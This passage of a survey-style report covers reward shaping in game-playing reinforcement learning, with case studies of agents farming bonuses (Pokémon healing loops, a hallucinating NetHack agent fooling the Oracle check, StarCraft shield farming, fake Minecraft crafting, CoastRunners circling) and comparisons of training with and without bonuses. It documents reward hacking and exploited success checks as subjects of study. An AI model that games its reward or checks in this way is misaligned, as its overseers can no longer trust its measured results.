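The healing bonus rewarded an agent when its creatures regained health but didn't penalise it when they lost health, the same flaw as in the bicycle's bonus. Restoring one creature from almost no health to full health earned nearly 2.5, more than the reward for an event. Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave. Bulbasaur and a Zubat could each regain health by draining it from the other, so a battle could go on almost endlessly. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for agents that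 started with Squirtle.

| Starting creature | Reached the second gym's city, with healing bonus | Without healing bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | 85% | 91% |
| Charmander | 53% | 88% |
| Bulbasaur | 0% | 26% |

Removing the bonus helped most where agents had farmed it. Some Charmander agents had also farmed it, by fighting near the first town and returning to the player's mother to heal. For Squirtle, the difference was no larger than the variation between runs, and the bonus may have helped later in the game. Without it, the agents almost never visited the healing centres, and the share that beat the second gym leader fell from 27% to 7%.

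Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, also distorted what the agent learned. When Pleines and colleagues let the agent choose its starting creature, it consistently picked Charmander, a poor choice against the first gym leader. Charmander was one or two steps closer than the others, so the reward for choosing it came sooner. The gym fight was over 3,000 steps away, and at their discount factor of 0.997, a reward that distant counts for about 0.01% of its value.

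*Pokémon Red* remains difficult to train on. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) note in *PokeRL* that agents have cleared the first two gyms with the help of many bonuses, but still often repeat actions, use menus pointlessly or wander aimlessly. Their system adds explicit checks for loops, and its goals are limited to leaving the house, reaching the tall grass and winning the first battle.

### Hallucinating the Oracle in NetHack

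All the bonuses above treat anything unfamiliar as worth seeing. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model to judge which events in the dungeon game NetHack were worth rewarding. NetHack describes many events in short messages, such as one announcing that a door has opened. The researchers showed the language model pairs of messages and asked which it preferred. They then trained a smaller network to give each message m a value r(m) that matched those preferences. The agent's bonus was

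bonus = r(m) / N(m)^β if r(m) is at least ε, and 0 otherwise

N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, so repeating an event earns less each time. The threshold ε removes messages that the language model did not clearly favour.

Agents trained only on the exploration bonus scored more points than agents trained only on the game score, and agents trained on both scored higher still. They survived longer, partly because they learned to fight instead of rushing down into the dungeon.

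Klissarov and colleagues also had agents look for the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents received a task reward of 50 for standing near the Oracle. Earlier methods had made no real progress on this task without human demonstrations. With the bonus added, agents succeeded about 30% of the time, even though they almost never left the first level.

Instead, an agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. It killed and ate the mold. A hallucinating player sees monsters as randomly chosen other characters. The agent then stayed close to another monster, without attacking it, until that monster happened to look like the Oracle. The success check tested only which character appeared beside the agent, so the agent received the reward of 50.

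The agents in the noisy-TV maze and in Whidden's first town gave up progress to collect a bonus. The NetHack agent collected the task reward, and the flaw was in the check that granted it, as in CoastRunners. The bonus made the agent good enough at surviving and fighting to discover that flaw. Agents trained on the task reward alone found neither the flaw nor the Oracle, so comparing success rates with and without the bonus would have made the bonus look like a clear improvement.

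Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward alone led to sensible behaviour and the trick appeared only when they combined the two. The bonus did affect which solution the agent found. When the researchers reworded the instructions to the language model without changing their meaning much, the resulting agent went down into the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. But the faulty check remained, so another agent could still discover it. The researchers also tested a corrected task that counted success only when the agent was not hallucinating. Agents with the bonus still found the Oracle, though less often.

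## What do agents learn when they are paid for damage, pickups and other steps toward winning?

Agents rewarded for steps toward winning learn to take those steps, and this often helps them win. The rewards cause problems when an agent can repeat a step without getting closer to winning, or can trigger the reward without really taking the step.

An event bonus seems safer than a bonus for moving or facing because an agent can't collect it by standing still, and events such as hitting an enemy or picking up a tool usually happen on the way to a win. The idea of rewarding intermediate steps comes from animal training. In the lecture notes *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. If the trainer stops giving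 treats for entering the closet once the dog has learned that step, the dog has no reason to keep walking in and out. Game designers, however, often keep all their bonuses in place throughout training.

### Events that can happen again

If each rewarded event can happen only once, the total bonus is limited. Ten items worth 0.1 each add at most 1, however the agent plays. If an event can recur, the agent can collect its bonus without limit, which creates the kind of reward loop described earlier.

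How much the loop is worth depends on how soon the event can recur. If an agent has just earned a bonus of b and can earn it again every k steps, the repeats are worth

bγ^k + bγ^(2k) + bγ^(3k) + … = b × γ^k / (1 − γ^k)

| Steps between repeats | Value of all repeats, γ = 0.99 | Value of all repeats, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5b | 99b |
| 50 | 1.5b | 19b |
| 200 | 0.15b | 4.5b |

At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent gains little by waiting for an item that reappears every 200 steps. At 0.999, the item's future reappearances are together worth more than four immediate pickups, so a designer who raises the discount factor to help the agent plan further ahead may also make farming the item more attractive.

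Two simulated football projects used different reward schemes to keep players from profiting by repeatedly losing and regaining the ball. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) gives a player a large reward the first time the ball comes within kicking distance. After that, the player earns more only by kicking or dribbling the ball closer to the opponents' goal, and it loses reward for moving far from the ball. *Diversity is Strength* (2023) gives 1 for a goal and 0.2 for winning possession, but takes away 0.2 for losing possession, so a player gains nothing by giving the ball away and winning it back.

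A second bonus can let agents gain reward by repeating a cycle of actions, even when a penalty had removed that gain. *Diversity is Strength* also gives some of its agents 0.1 for a successful slide. If the slide wins the ball, an agent that received both the possession and slide rewards would get −0.2 for losing possession, 0.2 for regaining it and 0.1 for the slide, a net gain of 0.1 per cycle.

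Designers can also put event bonuses in potential-based form. Klassen describes a grid where the agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is

Φ = −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 × t

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. In a game where the agent could drop a flag and pick it up again, dropping it would cost the same 8.

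### Touching the ball

In the best-known failure of an event bonus, David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a robot football agent for touching the ball, since a team needs the ball to score. The agent reportedly learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The list *Specification Gaming Examples* traces the story to Ng and colleagues' 1999 paper. In Parr's version, the agent never tried to score.

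The agent could keep collecting the reward because the ball was still there after each touch. Suppose a touch earns 0.01, a goal earns 1, and the agent can touch the ball ten times a second. Ten seconds of vibrating against the ball then earns as much as a goal, and is much easier to learn. Rocket League bots that pushed the ball along instead of shooting had learned to collect reward in a similar way.

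Ng and colleagues attribute some well-known "bugs" of this sort to bonuses that are not potential-based. A potential-based bonus would reward the agent for reaching the ball and penalize it for leaving, so touching the ball repeatedly would bring no lasting gain.

Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, describe a different safeguard. They built a team for the 1998 RoboCup, a robot football contest, by genetic programming, which breeds and mutates programs instead of training one agent by reinforcement learning. They ranked everything they wanted from the team and scaled the amounts so that each item outweighed all the items below it combined:

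| What counted | Most it could change a team's result |
|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | Less than 0.001 |
| Kicking the ball | Less than 0.01 |
| Keeping the ball out of the team's own half | Less than 0.1 |
| Turning and running at least once | Less than 1 |
| Scoring goals | 1 to 10 |
| Winning the match | 20 more than a draw, 30 more than a loss |

Even a thousand kicks could earn a team at most 0.01, so kicking made a difference only between teams that were otherwise almost equal. Andre and Teller write that the smaller rewards had no appreciable effect once a team could score against an opponent. Their team won one match, drew one and lost one, and finished behind 17 others. The paper doesn't mention the vibrating agent, so it's unclear whether they ranked the rewards this way in response to it.

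The ranking is clearest for the result of a single match. When luck affects the outcome, the average reward matters, and two strategies may differ only slightly in their chance of scoring. A kicking bonus of 0.01 could then outweigh an extra 0.5% chance of a goal worth 1, although the team would lose very little as a result.

### Letting the shields grow back

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit in an army. Its designers added a bonus for damage, measured by the hit points and shield points enemy units lost. Units of one race, the Protoss, regain their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents would pass up the chance to kill a Protoss unit, let its shield recover and then damage it again.

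Whether an agent earns more by repeatedly destroying an enemy's shield than by winning depends on how quickly the shield recovers. Suppose an enemy has 80 hit points and 80 shield points, the agent earns 1 for each point it removes, and it has just destroyed the shield. Killing the enemy now earns 80 plus the reward for winning. If the agent can let the shield recover and destroy it again every 20 steps, the repeats are worth about 359 at a discount factor of 0.99, so killing is better only if the win adds more than 279. If each round takes 100 steps, the repeats are worth about 46, and killing is better even with no reward for the win.

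Samvelyan describes the behaviour as far from effective play but gives no win rates, so it isn't clear how many battles the agents lost because of it. The designers patched the exploit, but Samvelyan doesn't explain how. One option would be to subtract recovered shield points from the reward. Another would be to reward only damage to hit points, which Protoss units don't regain, but then agents would get no credit for breaking through a shield.

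Removing the damage bonus did not always prevent agents from exploiting the training setup. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the project, recalls early experiments without any bonus rewards in which training seemed to be going well because the reward kept rising. The agents had learned to run outside the area where the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over their units and fought the battle competently. The designers fixed this by changing what happened at the area's boundary.

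### Items that nobody crafted

An agent can also collect a bonus for an event that never happened. OpenAI trained agents to play Minecraft, a game of mining and building, with the same mouse and keyboard controls that people use. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, though skilled players usually need more than 20. To make one, players chop logs, saw them into planks, build a crafting table, make wooden and then stone tools, mine iron ore, smelt it in a furnace, and use an iron pickaxe to dig for diamonds.

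In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), the agent earned a reward for each item in the chain, with smaller rewards for items it needed in bulk and larger ones for items near the end. The researchers compared agents that started from different networks. One began with random settings. Another, the foundation model, had learned to imitate people from about 70,000 hours of online video. A third, the early-game model, was the foundation model with extra training on videos of people starting a new game.

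| Starting network | Reward after training | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Almost none | Occasional sticks, no reliable supply of logs |
| Foundation model | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | 25 | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

The agent that started from the early-game model made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for human players with the same goal. Humans still made the diamond pickaxe itself more often than the agent, with a rate of 12%. The random network shows a limit of event bonuses, since rewards for a dozen later items don't help an agent that can't reliably obtain the first.

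Dharna and colleagues report that the agent trained from the foundation model found a flaw in the reward. If a player clicks an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without using up any materials. The game doesn't count the item as crafted, and the player can't use it. But the training program gave the agent the full reward because the item was in the inventory.

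The Minecraft agent's main problem was getting stuck on a poor strategy, rather than repetition. A fake crafting table earned the same reward as a real one but couldn't be used to make tools, so an agent that settled for it lost every later reward in the chain. Even under the flawed reward, faking items earned less than making real ones, as the agent that reached 25 shows. The StarCraft agents, by contrast, may have found the highest-reward strategy available to them.

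The OpenAI researchers suspect that the early-game model avoided the trap because it had a strong habit of making basic items properly. Before any reinforcement learning, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model. An agent that often has a real table will sometimes make a real pickaxe, and it learns from the rewards that follow that real items are worth more. To preserve the habit during training, the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the original network's behaviour. Without the penalty, even the early-game agent stalled at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

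The two accounts disagree about how much the fake items hurt training. Dharna and colleagues write that the agent trained from the foundation model never had the table it needed for a wooden pickaxe. According to *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the agent learned to mine iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe, but not to smelt it. The paper's explanation is that the foundation model smelted iron by chance too rarely for training to reinforce it. Both accounts could be partly right if the agent faked the furnace, since a fake furnace can't smelt anything, but that is a guess. Repeating the training from the same network with a corrected check would settle the question. Rewarding the act of crafting instead of the item's presence would have been the more direct fix.

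### Putting off the enemy's turn

Penalties for setbacks can also mislead an agent. A hobbyist describes an example in an informal blog post from April 2026, titled *Reward Shaping* like the lecture notes mentioned earlier. The agent played fights in the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. On each turn, the player uses as many cards as their resources allow and then ends the turn, after which the enemy attacks.

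The first version of the agent received only 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After thousands of fights it still played more or less at random. The second version lost reward whenever it lost health and gained a little for each enemy it killed. It won 40–50% of its fights, but it put off ending its turn by playing every card it could, including useless ones. Fights that normally take five or six turns lasted more than 40. The agent lost less health per turn than a normal player, but harmful effects built up over the long fights and often killed it.

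Discounting is a better explanation than the hobbyist's, which is that the reward penalised health lost per step instead of per fight. An agent that adds up its penalties over a whole fight without discounting already minimises the health it loses per fight. To see the effect of discounting, suppose a player with 80 health can either win in five turns of four decisions each, losing 8 health per turn, or stall for 40 turns of five decisions each, losing 2 per turn until it dies.

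| Strategy | Health lost | Discounted loss at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Win quickly | 40 | 35.5 |
| Stall and die | 80 | 33.6 |

Ignoring the small rewards for kills, an agent that stalls until it dies scores slightly higher because so much of the damage comes late. The post doesn't include the agent's discount factor, and an agent that hadn't learned to predict its death could behave the same way.

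The third version received −0.01 for each turn, between 1 and 2 for winning, depending on its remaining health, and −1 for losing. It received another −2 if it lost all its health. It won 70–85% of its fights, in four to eight turns each. The hobbyist credits the turn penalty with ending the stalling. However, 34 extra turns reduced the total reward by only 0.34, while the difference between winning and losing was at least 2, so the reward for winning may have mattered more. The post doesn't include results for a version with only one of the changes.

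The second version won far more often than the first, whose win rate the post puts at about 5%. Its bonuses improved the score but also taught the agent to stall. The win rate alone gave little sign of the stalling, which the hobbyist noticed from a graph of how long the fights lasted.

### When the agent farms the game's own points

Agents also repeatedly collect points that were part of the original game. In the boat race CoastRunners, targets that earned points reappeared after the boat hit them. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players. OpenAI reported that completing the course normally could not earn as high a score.

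OpenAI had included the game in a set of racing tests, assuming that points would reflect racing skill. In its post, OpenAI doesn't report a fix but suggests several, such as having the agent imitate human players or asking people to judge its attempts. A bonus for finishing might also have helped, if it was worth more than the points the agent could have earned by continuing to circle. Dharna and colleagues add that the layout was partly responsible, because the agent would probably not have circled on a course without the lagoon.

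In NetHack, agents score points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper into the dungeon. New monsters keep appearing, so an agent can keep scoring on the early levels, where the monsters are easier to kill. Many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge did this. It kept them from going deeper, though it can hardly have prevented many wins, since agents almost never win NetHack. Dharna and colleagues describe no fix for this, and wins are too rare to be the only reward.

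*Specification Gaming Examples* lists similar behaviour in older arcade games. In *Elevator Action*, an agent stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over for a small reward each time. In *Q\*bert*, a program lured an opponent into following it off a cliff. The program lost a life in the fall but earned enough points from the opponent's death to gain another, so it could do this forever.

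Rewards for steps toward winning can mislead an agent whether a researcher or the game's designer chose them. Points for hitting a target or killing a monster work well for people because they already know they are supposed to finish the race or leave the first floor.

### How often does this happen?

These cases show that agents can farm event bonuses and game points, and most show how, but they don't show how often it happens. Dharna and colleagues chose 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers because the results were surprising. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues at Google DeepMind had about 60 examples from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. Researchers don't submit ordinary successes to such lists, such as an agent that received a bonus for picking up ammunition and then played well.

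The lists don't show how often agents fail because they omit the number of agents that could have failed. The 60 examples would represent one project in ten if they came from 600 training projects, or one in a thousand if they came from 60,000. The lists also mix farmed bonuses with simulator bugs, flawed scores and programs that evolved instead of learning from reward. Several examples appear on more than one list, so adding the lists together would count them twice.

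The true rate could also be higher than the lists suggest, because a designer who sees an agent farming a bonus usually changes the bonus and may never write about it. Some farming is also hard to notice. Viewers would easily spot a boat on fire in a lagoon, but they could mistake an agent that spends 5% of each match collecting unnecessary items for a slightly weak player.

Anecdotes rarely measure the harm either. The accounts of the football and StarCraft agents don't include scores from agents trained without the bonus. The *Slay the Spire 2* post compares versions, but each version trained for only an hour or two, and several rewards changed at once between versions.

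## Do agents trained with a bonus score worse than agents trained without it?

Agents trained with a bonus sometimes score worse than agents trained without it, but usually they don't. When researchers have trained matching agents with and without a bonus, the bonus has greatly raised the score in a few games where points are rare and made little difference in many others. In some games it has lowered the score, occasionally to almost nothing.

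### What makes the comparison fair

The difference in score between agents trained with and without a bonus measures the bonus's effect only if everything else matches. Both need the same learning algorithm, neural network and amount of training, and the researcher has to judge both on the game score alone.

The amount of training includes any attempts used to design the bonus. Wang and colleagues used up to 1,500 extra attempts to refine the bonuses for their grid puzzles, so they also trained agents without a bonus for 4,500 attempts instead of 3,000. On DoorKey-8×8, the extra attempts raised the success rate without a bonus from 2.3% to 4.7%, compared with 97.6% for agents with refined bonuses.

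Matching the number of attempts made much more difference on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Agents trained on the simulator's standard reward averaged 453 after 1,000 attempts and 882 after 1,600. Agents with refined rewards, which had used 1,600 attempts in total, averaged 525, slightly better than the standard-reward agents after 1,000 attempts but much worse than them after 1,600.

Two runs of the same program can also end with very different scores, because training involves many random choices. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and researchers repeat each version with several seeds. Suppose scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 28 points, so researchers could easily miss the effect of a bonus that lowers the score by 25. With five runs of each version,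 the standard deviation of the average difference falls to about 13.

### Novelty bonuses on 60 Atari games

*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compares agents trained with and without a bonus across 60 Atari games. It uses Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to the kind of learning Lample and Chaplot used for Doom. Every agent trained for 200 million frames, over a month of continuous play.

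The agent without a bonus explored by ε-greedy, meaning it sometimes ignored its estimates and picked a random action. At first all its actions were random, and this share fell to 1% over the first million frames. The agents with bonuses did the same, so the bonus was the only difference. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested bonuses based on pseudo-counts, next-state prediction error and a fixed random network, which the section on exploring describes. They chose the weight of each bonus by its results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was common practice, and used that weight for every game.

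The table gives average scores at the end of training for the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard to explore and as rarely giving rewards.

| Game | No bonus | Pseudo-count | Next-state error | Fixed random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 780 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
| *Freeway* | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 |
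| *Pitfall!* | −5 | −7 | −36 | −2 |
| *Private Eye* | 26,039 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
| *Solaris* | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 1,684 |
| *Venture* | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 |

The bonuses clearly helped only on *Montezuma's Revenge*. On *Gravitar*, they lowered the score by 28% to 38%. On *Private Eye*, the result depends heavily on when the agents are compared. After 50 million frames, the agent with the next-state bonus had 12,156 points and the agent without a bonus had 128, but by 200 million frames their scores were level.

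These games were considered hard because older agents exploring by ε-greedy scored badly on them. Rainbow did well on several of them without a bonus, which left less room for a bonus to improve its score. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's memory may provide some of the same benefit as a bonus. Rainbow replays surprising moments more often than ordinary ones, so it can learn a lot from an event it has seen only a few times.

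In games where exploring is easy, the pseudo-count bonus usually lowered the score. It cut the *Space Invaders* score by 47%, from 4,172 to 2,229, although it raised the *Seaquest* score from 16,045 to 27,028. The other bonuses had less effect. Across all 60 games, the agent with the random-network bonus scored higher than the agent without a bonus in 25, lower in 34 and the same in one. In nearly two-thirds of the games, the two scores were within 10% of each other.

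Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested fewer games in an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, and concluded that bonuses typically lowered scores on the easier ones. On the full set of games, they later found gains and losses of roughly equal size.

A few of the losses were extreme:

| Game | Bonus | Score without it | Score with it |
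|---|---|---|---|
| *Chopper Command* | Fixed random network | 12,578 | 2,675 |
| *Elevator Action* | Pseudo-count | 75,946 | 0 |
| *Enduro* | Next-state error | 2,153 | 32 |

Ali Taïga and colleagues don't describe what these agents did instead of scoring. The *Elevator Action* agent had no points at any stage, so it may never have learned how to score. The *Enduro* agent did learn, but its score then collapsed, from 1,683 points after 50 million frames to 238 after 100 million and 32 after 200 million. One would expect this if the agent had learned to pursue the bonus instead of points, but training can also break down for other reasons.

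The weights might have caused this result, since a weight that suits *Montezuma's Revenge* could be too large for an easier game. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned the weights of two of the bonuses on five other games. The best weight for the random-network bonus was the same as before, and the best weight for the pseudo-count bonus was five times smaller. Neither bonus did better on easy games outside the five used for tuning.

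More training didn't help much. When the researchers extended some runs to a billion frames, scores on the hard games mostly levelled off or fell, and only the random-network agent kept improving on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers think the other agents' bonuses had faded by then, when those agents were also taking very few random actions.

Their results partly contradict those of Burda and colleagues, whose next-state bonus greatly lowered the score on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Here, a similar bonus more than tripled it. The learning algorithms differed, as did some details of the bonus. The effect on the score therefore depends on the agent as well as on the bonus, so a result for one algorithm may not hold for another.

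The random-network bonus may also work better than the study suggests. Burda and colleagues combined it with other techniques, such as separate estimates for the score and the bonus. Ali Taïga and colleagues left these techniques out to compare the bonuses alone, but a designer would probably use them with the bonus.

NoisyNets, a method with no bonus, improved scores most consistently. It adds adjustable random noise to the agent's neural network, so the agent tries different actions while still learning only from the game score. It raised the *Asterix* score from 17,337 to 42,993. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it reached 2,435, about half of what the best bonuses achieved.

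### Two tests in Generals.io

Generals.io is a browser strategy game in which two players spread across a grid, build armies and try to capture each other's base. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. Games last hundreds of turns, so the reward is very sparse.

In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent to imitate human players, then had it play against earlier versions of itself. During self-play, they added a potential-based bonus for holding more land, soldiers and castles than the opponent. Without the bonus, the agent soon spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. With the bonus, it built up its advantage and took fewer risks. Over 2,000 games, the agent trained with the bonus won 71.9% of the time against the agent trained without it.

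That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 163 points on the Elo scale, a rating system also used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games. But the lead was only about 40 points when both agents played a third agent that had only imitated humans. The third agent lost 68.8% of its games to the agent trained without the bonus and 73.6% to the agent trained with it. The agent trained without the bonus had become a reckless attacker, and the bonus may have made the other agent especially good at beating that kind of opponent.

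Straka and Schmid compared one agent trained with a bonus with one trained without it. Their margin of error of about 2 percentage points accounts for luck in the games used to compare the agents, but not for luck in training.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison with four runs for each reward. All eight agents started from random settings, without human games to imitate, and each trained on one graphics processor. The potential was

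Φ = 0.3 × log(a/a′) / log 1.6 + 0.3 × log(l/l′) / log 1.3

where a and a′ are the sizes of the two players' armies, and l and l′ are the amounts of land they hold. Each of the two fractions stays between −1 and 1. A player with 20% more soldiers and 20% more land than the opponent has a potential of about 0.32, roughly a third of the value of a win. The potential returns to zero when the game ends. Since the players start level and there is no discounting, the bonuses over a whole game add up to zero, whoever wins.

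The agents trained with the bonus were behind on average at first, then moved ahead. After 24 hours, they led by about 150 Elo points and won 75% of their games against the agents trained without it. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 93 points and they won 65%. By then, the best agent without the bonus had a higher rating than two of the four agents with it.

The result after 48 hours varied widely between seeds. In two of the four pairs, the agents scored within 2 points of each other. In the other two, the agent with the bonus led by 152 and 219 points. The average lead of 93 points has a standard error of about 55, so four pairs are too few to tell how much of an advantage remained.

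The agents trained without the bonus also had some help besides the score. In both groups, training began with the two bases only 2 to 6 steps apart, so even an unskilled agent would sometimes capture one. The bases moved further apart as the agent improved. Straka and colleagues found that training at full distance from the start was ineffective because a beginner almost never won.

The strongest agent in the project trained for seven days on four graphics processors without the bonus. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play and beat the two highest-rated human players 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18. It won 22 of 23 games against Straka and Schmid's earlier agent, which had trained with a bonus, and lost the other to a connection failure.

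Those matches were not a fair test of the bonus, because the two agents had different networks and the newer one had far more training. But they show that an agent can play this game at the top level without a bonus. Straka and colleagues expect the bonus's advantage to shrink further with longer training, but their comparison ends at 48 hours.

Both projects used potential-based bonuses, which don't change the game's Nash equilibria. The experiments therefore measure a bonus's effect on learning speed and on the style of play agents develop during training. They don't test what happens when an agent can collect the bonus repeatedly instead of pursuing a higher game score.

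### OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the best-known agent trained with bonuses in a strategy game. OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The agent makes about 20,000 decisions in a typical game, 27 times the average number of turns in the Generals.io agent's practice games.

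Berner and colleagues wanted the agent to win, but they also rewarded it for events such as collecting resources and factored in character deaths. They chose these rewards at the start, based on their knowledge of the game, and made only small changes afterward. They also subtracted the opposing team's reward from the agent's, as Rocket League bot builders often do.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Berner and colleagues write that the extra rewards were important for successful training.

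The bonuses evidently didn't prevent OpenAI Five from playing extremely well, but it is harder to tell whether they made it play worse than it would have without them. OpenAI Five was trained in a single run over ten months, and no comparable agent was trained on wins alone for the same time. Berner and colleagues add that experiments were so expensive that they settled many design choices without full ablations.

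### Staying close to the attacker in capture-the-flag

Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, tested bonuses in a simulated game of capture-the-flag between two marine robots. They trained the defender, which scores points for tagging an attacker and loses points if the attacker takes the flag or the defender leaves the field. One attacker followed a fixed path and ignored the defender, while a harder one tried to dodge it.

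Defenders received a bonus for being close to the attacker and a penalty for being close to the edge of the field. The paper describes both as potential-based, but its formulas base the reward at each step on the distance itself instead of on the change in a potential, so a defender could keep collecting the bonus by following the attacker without tagging it.

The defender generally learned faster with these bonuses. Its final score stayed the same or fell slightly against the easy attacker, and fell by about 20% against the hard one. Doubling how steeply the bonuses changed with distance removed the 20% loss, while halving it made results worse against both attackers.

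The paper's account of the easy attacker is inconsistent. In one passage, the steeper bonuses slow the defender's learning and lower its score, and in another they save it 5,000 to 10,000 training steps. Whichever passage is correct, the best setting depended on the opponent.

Combining the two bonuses also led the defender to go out of bounds often against the hard attacker, because the bonus for approaching the attacker outweighed the penalty for approaching the edge. Giving the boundary penalty about twice the weight of the tagging bonus could fix this.

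Kliem and Dasgupta also rewarded the defender for saving energy by standing still or keeping a steady course. Against the hard attacker, this cut its score by 50% to 60%. The defender learned to wait beside its own flag, let the attacker take it, and tag the attacker on the way out. Kliem and Dasgupta conclude that a designer can add such a goal without greatly harming performance, but a loss this large seems to contradict that. The loss may still be acceptable to a designer whose robots run on batteries, because saving energy is then part of the aim and the game score alone is not the right measure.

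### Different bonuses for the same puzzle

The Atari and Generals.io experiments repeated training with the same bonuses but different seeds. Wang and colleagues also varied the bonus by asking a language model to write a new reward function for each run. In some runs, the agent then practised for 500 attempts and the language model revised its function based on the results, up to three times. The table gives success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

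| Puzzle | No bonus | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

The bonuses helped most where agents without them rarely succeeded. On LavaGap, the first versions of the bonuses lowered success by 26 percentage points, which is more than variation between runs can easily explain. With the revised versions, success was 10 points lower than without a bonus, a gap that could be due to chance.

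The 58.3% average for DoorKey-8×8 combines reward functions that worked with others that failed. Wang and colleagues found that success rates had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points when they trained with one function and ten seeds, compared with 47.5 points when they used ten functions and one seed. A designer who tests one bonus with many seeds can therefore measure its effect very precisely and still know little about how another bonus would perform. On KeyCorridor, the choice of function accounted for only about half of the variation, and that estimate is very uncertain.

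Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote these functions from basic instructions. The first versions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, with fuller instructions reached 91.1% on DoorKey-8×8 and 84.2% on KeyCorridor. Some of the failures therefore came from the designer's poor understanding of the puzzle rather than from the use of bonuses.

### Do more capable agents lose more?

A more capable agent should be better at finding flaws in its reward, so it might lose more score than a weaker agent that never finds them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents on flawed rewards and measuring how well they did on the intended reward. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks and, in some tests, how long the agents trained.

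They tested only *Riverraid*, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies. In one test, they rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, then measured its ordinary game score. Agents with larger networks shot less but scored more, because they flew better and survived much longer, which earned them points for passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, letting them earn the survival reward without flying anywhere.

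In another *Riverraid* test, the agent was supposed to survive while moving smoothly, but the penalty for jerky movement was too small. If J measures jerkiness, w is the proper weight of the penalty and v is the smaller weight used in training, then

training reward = survival − vJ = (survival − wJ) + (w − v)J

Making the penalty too small is therefore the same as adding a bonus for jerky movement to the correct reward. At first, longer training improved both the training reward and the intended one. With further training, the training reward kept rising while the intended reward fell, so a designer who stopped early would not have seen the problem.

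Outside games, the results were more worrying. Pan and colleagues tested seven flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and diabetes treatment. The intended reward fell in five cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. For example, when they rewarded high average speed instead of short journeys, small networks let a car merge onto a motorway, but larger ones kept it waiting on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down.

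The two *Riverraid* tests differ in whether the skills that earn the training reward also earn the intended reward. In the first test, an agent good enough to survive without shooting also passes more checkpoints, so greater skill increases its score. In the second, the goal is to fly smoothly. Jerky flying may help the plane dodge, but it counts against that goal, so greater skill increases the loss.

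Agents that learn better can also gain less from a bonus. Rainbow already scored well on most of the supposedly hard Atari games, and the best Generals.io agent reached the top without a bonus. For agents like these, a bonus with even a small flaw may not be worth adding.

### Form, weight and training time

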